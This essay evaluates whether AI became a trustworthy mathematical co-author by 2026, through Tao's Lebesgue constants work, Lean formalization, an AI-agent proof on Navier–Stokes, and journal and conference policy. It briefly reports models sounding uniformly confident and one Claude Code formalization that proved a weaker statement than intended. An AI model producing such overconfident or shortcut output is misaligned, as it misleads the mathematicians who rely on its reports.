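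Tao thought models might need only one or two more rounds of improvement, along with better links to other tools, to reach the level of a competent graduate student. He expected a model at that level to be of significant use in research. By March 2026, according to OpenAI Academy, he considered the models of the day "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics.

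## Did AI become a trustworthy co-author by 2026?

Tao's forecast takes up one sentence of the anthology essay. Tao expected "2026-level AI", used properly, to be "a trustworthy co-author" for research mathematicians and for people in many other fields, once it was connected to proof verifiers, internet search, symbolic mathematics packages and similar tools. Some parts of this are easier to test than others:

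- The date is approximate, because he wrote "say" before it. AI that fitted the rest of the description in late 2025 or early 2027 would be close enough.
- The tools are part of the forecast. A chatbot that gets a proof wrong with no proof assistant or search engine isn't a counterexample.
- Tao didn't define "used properly", so a defender could blame any failure on the user. A fair test is whether an experienced mathematician who checks the output gets good results.
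- Mathematicians trust a good co-author to be right most of the time and to admit when they are unsure. A "trustworthy" AI should do both. On a weaker reading, it is enough if the AI and the checking tools together produce reliable proofs.
- A "co-author" has to supply ideas or proofs that would earn a person a place on the author list. Formatting the bibliography doesn't count.

### Tao's own verdict

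Tao said in The Atlantic in February 2026 that critics had called his forecast too ambitious or too pessimistic, but that its schedule had turned out almost exactly right, with AI contributing like a junior co-author. He also complained that the confidence expressed in models' output is inaccurate, which counts against the stronger reading of "trustworthy". If a junior colleague admits to doubts about one step, collaborators know where to check, but if a model's argument sounds equally certain throughout, they have to check all of it.

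At a conference in March, he said that AI in mathematics and theoretical physics now "saves more time than it wastes". That is a lower standard than co-authorship, and GPT-4 had already met it for some of his clerical work. According to OpenAI Academy, he found the models useful assistants but not peers. They were better at scanning known methods and finding relevant literature than at having deep original ideas. They also let him check with little effort whether an idea fails immediately, so he could try "crazier things".

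Tao was judging his own forecast, and his March remarks appear on the website of a company that sells the models. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, a commentary on Tao's recent statements, reports that the mathematician Michael Harris criticized him in June for publicly endorsing OpenAI. Tao's research is better evidence than his assessments because he has described in detail what AI did in it.

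### The Lebesgue constants paper

Suppose someone knows the values of a function at n points, called nodes, between −1 and 1. Exactly one polynomial of degree less than n takes those values at the nodes. The *Lebesgue constant* measures how much this procedure can magnify errors in the values. If it is 10, errors of 0.01 can become an error of 0.1 in the polynomial.

Paul Erdős proved that no choice of nodes can make the constant much smaller than (2/π) log n. He and Pál Turán asked whether the same is true for the largest error on some smaller interval. In 1993 Erdős wrote that a version of this was probably true, but "we are very far from being able to prove this". In *Local Bernstein theory, and lower bounds for Lebesgue constants*, Tao (2026) proved it, along with a similar bound on the average magnification over the interval.

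AI helped mainly with the second result. Tao tells the story in a post of the same title on his blog, What's new (2026). He first reduced the problem to a simpler one about trigonometric polynomials. A trigonometric polynomial P of degree n is a constant plus multiples of the waves cos(jx) and sin(jx) for j from 1 to n. Suppose that P has 2n different roots x₁, ..., x₂ₙ from 0 up to 2π. Tao wanted to show that

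∫|P(x)| dx × (1/|P′(x₁)| + ... + 1/|P′(x₂ₙ)|) ≥ 8,

where the integral runs from 0 to 2π. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that he used for numerical experiments, suggested that the inequality was true but gave no direct clue to a proof.

Tao then tried to bound the two factors separately. Let c be the height of the highest-frequency wave in P. He conjectured that the first factor is at least 4c and the second at least 2/c, so their product would be at least 8. AlphaEvolve's numerical tests supported both guesses. He couldn't see how to prove the first, so he gave it to ChatGPT Pro, which identified it as a type of approximation problem and produced a proof.

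The proof is short. Shift and rescale P so that its highest-frequency wave is cos(nx), which makes c = 1. Let s(x) be the square wave that equals 1 where cos(nx) is positive and −1 where it is negative. Multiplying P by s can't make its integral larger than that of |P|, so ∫|P(x)| dx is at least ∫P(x)s(x) dx. The square wave is itself a sum of waves:

s(x) = (4/π)(cos(nx) − cos(3nx)/3 + cos(5nx)/5 − ...).

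The product of two waves with different frequencies integrates to 0 over the full interval. P contains no frequency above n, so the only product with a nonzero integral is (4/π)cos²(nx), which integrates to 4.

Tao proved the second bound with pen and paper, using the residue theorem from complex analysis. He thought AI could quite possibly have helped with this proof too.

The paper's disclosure lists other uses of AI. Chatbots located many of the references and suggested the basis for the proof of another lemma. Nat Sothanaphan used GPT to supply a rigorous proof of a further claim. Gemini drew most of the plots and Claude Code did routine typesetting, but Tao says the text is human-written apart from autocompletion.

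ChatGPT contributed much more than GPT-4 did in 2023, when it suggested generating functions. ChatGPT produced a complete proof of something Tao had been unable to prove. But Tao had found the simpler problem, split it in two and guessed both bounds, so the model had a well-defined task that suited a known technique. "Junior co-author" seems a fair description of ChatGPT, though Tao is the only author listed.

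### Weeks of Lean in hours

Tao's other evidence comes from a project he launched in 2025, the Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network (IEANTN). Explicit results in this field give numerical values for constants, rather than only establishing that the constants exist. The project aims to put a large collection of them into Lean, so that mathematicians can maintain and update them together.

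It is part of a larger effort to formalize the prime number theorem and related results. Alex Kontorovich, who designed the plan for that effort, recalled in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend would volunteer for one goal at a time, and that progress was slow but sure.

On 21 June 2026 Tao reported that over the previous few weeks AI had completed almost every task he posted for IEANTN within hours. Shortly before, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had taken weeks to claim and finish such tasks. In 2023 he had spent about an hour on each line of proof, even with Copilot.

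The new proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones, with redundant code and often the wrong level of abstraction, so reading and organizing them became the bottleneck. How much this matters depends on what the proof is for. In slides from May, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, Tao (2026) ranks formalizations by quality. The lowest level, a "bare proof", establishes that a theorem is true but is hard to reuse. The network (IEANTN) is one level up and tolerates loose organization for the sake of speed.

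This is strong evidence about formalization but weaker evidence about original research, because the project mostly deals with results that mathematicians already know how to prove.

### Navier–Stokes and formal proof

Less than three months later, AI went beyond the role of co-author. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof that it can reach infinite speed. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and a vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite.

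A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first ones on 1 September. Another model then took 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, assigned different groups to prove and disprove smoothness, and moved agents from other problems after a group of nearly 100 had solved a related problem about fluids without friction. They also used an AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. But the agents supplied the mathematical argument, so the humans were closer to research managers than to co-authors.

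According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents' solution relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The two had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up, but the force they needed was not smooth enough for the prize problem.

Readers can trust the result without trusting the 10,000 agents, because Lean checks every step the same way, regardless of who wrote it or how confident it sounds. A model could be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still be useful, provided that Lean rejects the failures.

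People still have to trust two other things. One is that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, which humans have to check. For example, if the goal is to prove that A equals B, a proof that B is 0 whenever A is 0 may be valid but establishes much less. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* reports that an expert found this kind of shortcut when reviewing one of Claude Code's formalizations in algebraic geometry. The other is that the checker works correctly. In July 2026, Lean and a second checker reportedly accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that exploited bugs in the software.

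Formal checking therefore satisfies the weaker reading of "trustworthy", which is arguably the one Tao intended, since he named proof verifiers first among the tools. It doesn't make the model's other output reliable, because Lean can't check an answer about whether an approach is promising or what the literature contains. In Science Friday's *Could AI make mathematicians obsolete*, the mathematician Emily Riehl described an argument that if an AI gives a proof in ordinary language that is beyond human understanding, mathematicians should perhaps throw it away and ask for a formalized one.

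Mathematicians also need to trust co-authors with unpublished ideas, and Lean can't help with that. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumors of their success. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release. It also says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) calls this a core trust question for AI-assisted science.

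### Can AI find errors by itself?

On 20 June 2023 a reader of Tao's blog asked whether models like GPT-4 could spot errors that human referees might miss. Tao replied that he didn't think unassisted error checking would be feasible "any time soon". He expected more progress in using LLMs to automate parts of formalization, with a proof assistant doing the checking.

He was right about formalization, but the first part of his answer has held up less well. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an LLM-based checker for published papers in AI research. Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, or 83%. It also proposed correct fixes for about three-quarters of the mistakes identified. Most of the problems were minor, and the 83% doesn't measure how many errors the checker missed. Still, a checker with that success rate would be well worth consulting. By August 2026,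 AI agents were finding faults in decades-old papers, according to Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026).

Deep errors in proofs are harder for models to find. The economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several models four published papers in economic theory, each with an error he had helped identify or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). ChatGPT Pro did best and sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs. Toda concluded that a competent human with a frontier model could outperform current peer review. The sample is small, and because the test dates from June 2026 at the latest, it may already understate what the best models can do.

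Mathematicians and computer scientists now routinely use AI to check papers, but people remain in charge. Tao and two colleagues each used GPT to find corrections to a draft of the Lebesgue constants paper. For its 2026 edition, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an automated review by a Gemini-based tool before they submitted. Tao was right if "any time soon" meant a year or so. If it meant three years, he was too pessimistic about routine mistakes, but probably still right that nobody should accept a long informal proof just because an AI found no mistakes in it.

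### Journals, students and haste

Tao also asked in the essay how journals would adapt when an AI-guided graduate student could produce an entry-level paper in less than a day. He wrote that this was possible "now", which is hard to reconcile with his low opinion of GPT-4's proofs. The claim is much more plausible in 2026. Avigad (2026) writes in *The Future of Mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, that AI can now easily generate results that would have been respectable publications a year earlier.

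STOC's organizers have a bigger problem than entry-level papers. Their *Explaining the New Policies* describes authors who can use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions. The organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. They limited each author to five papers and still received 1,665.

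The other new rules concern responsibility and understanding. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and authors must disclose any substantial use of AI. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Tao has proposed a similar test for publication in mathematics. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. The STOC call for papers also requires every listed author to be human, so an AI can't literally be a co-author there.

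The committee calls these policies experiments, and Tao had predicted such "courageous experiments". He had also predicted controversies and hasty decisions, and both occurred in September 2026. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results early after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologized for one of the three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, published a declaration. Tao (2026) posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and regretted that there had been no time for wider consultation. The signatories objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They wrote that companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work.

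They also worried about training, because mathematicians often give students problems to develop their skills, and a student who gets the answer from an AI may learn little. In the essay, Tao had asked whether universities would encourage students to use these tools, but he did not mention this danger. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, adds that the United States is weakening its training of mathematicians just as AI begins to produce research that someone will need to understand.

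### Answers and understanding

In another guest post on Tao's blog, *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) develops the signatories' main argument. He says the main value of solving a problem is the understanding that comes with it. Without that understanding, people can't tell which question to ask next. They can't get it by passively reading an answer. They have to rework the ideas themselves, and a badly explained proof makes this much harder.

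Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Even if the proof is valid, other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it, so it has had much less impact than one would hope. Cohn thinks current AI creates a similar problem on a larger scale, because it is much better at solving problems than at explaining its solutions. Someone has to turn its messy proofs into usable mathematics, and the profession gives little credit for that work.

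Cohn isn't saying that people should leave problems unsolved. He tried for years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and he counts her solution as a gain for everyone because it opened up new work for him and others. An answer alone can also be useful. Now that mathematicians know a smooth force can make a fluid blow up, they can stop trying to prove that it can't. But the answer doesn't explain much, and they would need an explanation for other equations.

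Jeremy Avigad is more hopeful, though he agrees that letting AI do the work separates solving problems from understanding them. He thinks AI has solved open problems mainly by combining available techniques, with great persistence and knowledge of the whole literature. Mathematicians could use that ability to attack harder problems and spend more of their own time deciding which questions and concepts are worth pursuing. His example is Bernhard Riemann's 1850s lecture on the foundations of geometry, which introduced the general idea of a manifold. The idea's benefits took decades to appear, so he doubts that any AI trained by rewarding successful solutions could have recognized its value.

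Tao hopes for something similar. IEEE Spectrum, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes his vision of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines divide up a problem, with humans doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work.

The Lebesgue constants paper is a small example of how this can work. ChatGPT's proof covered only trigonometric polynomials, but Tao needed a similar result for a wider class of functions. After more discussion with the model, he replaced the sum of waves with an argument from complex analysis that served the same purpose. He could not have learned how to make this change from a Lean certificate that the original proof was correct.
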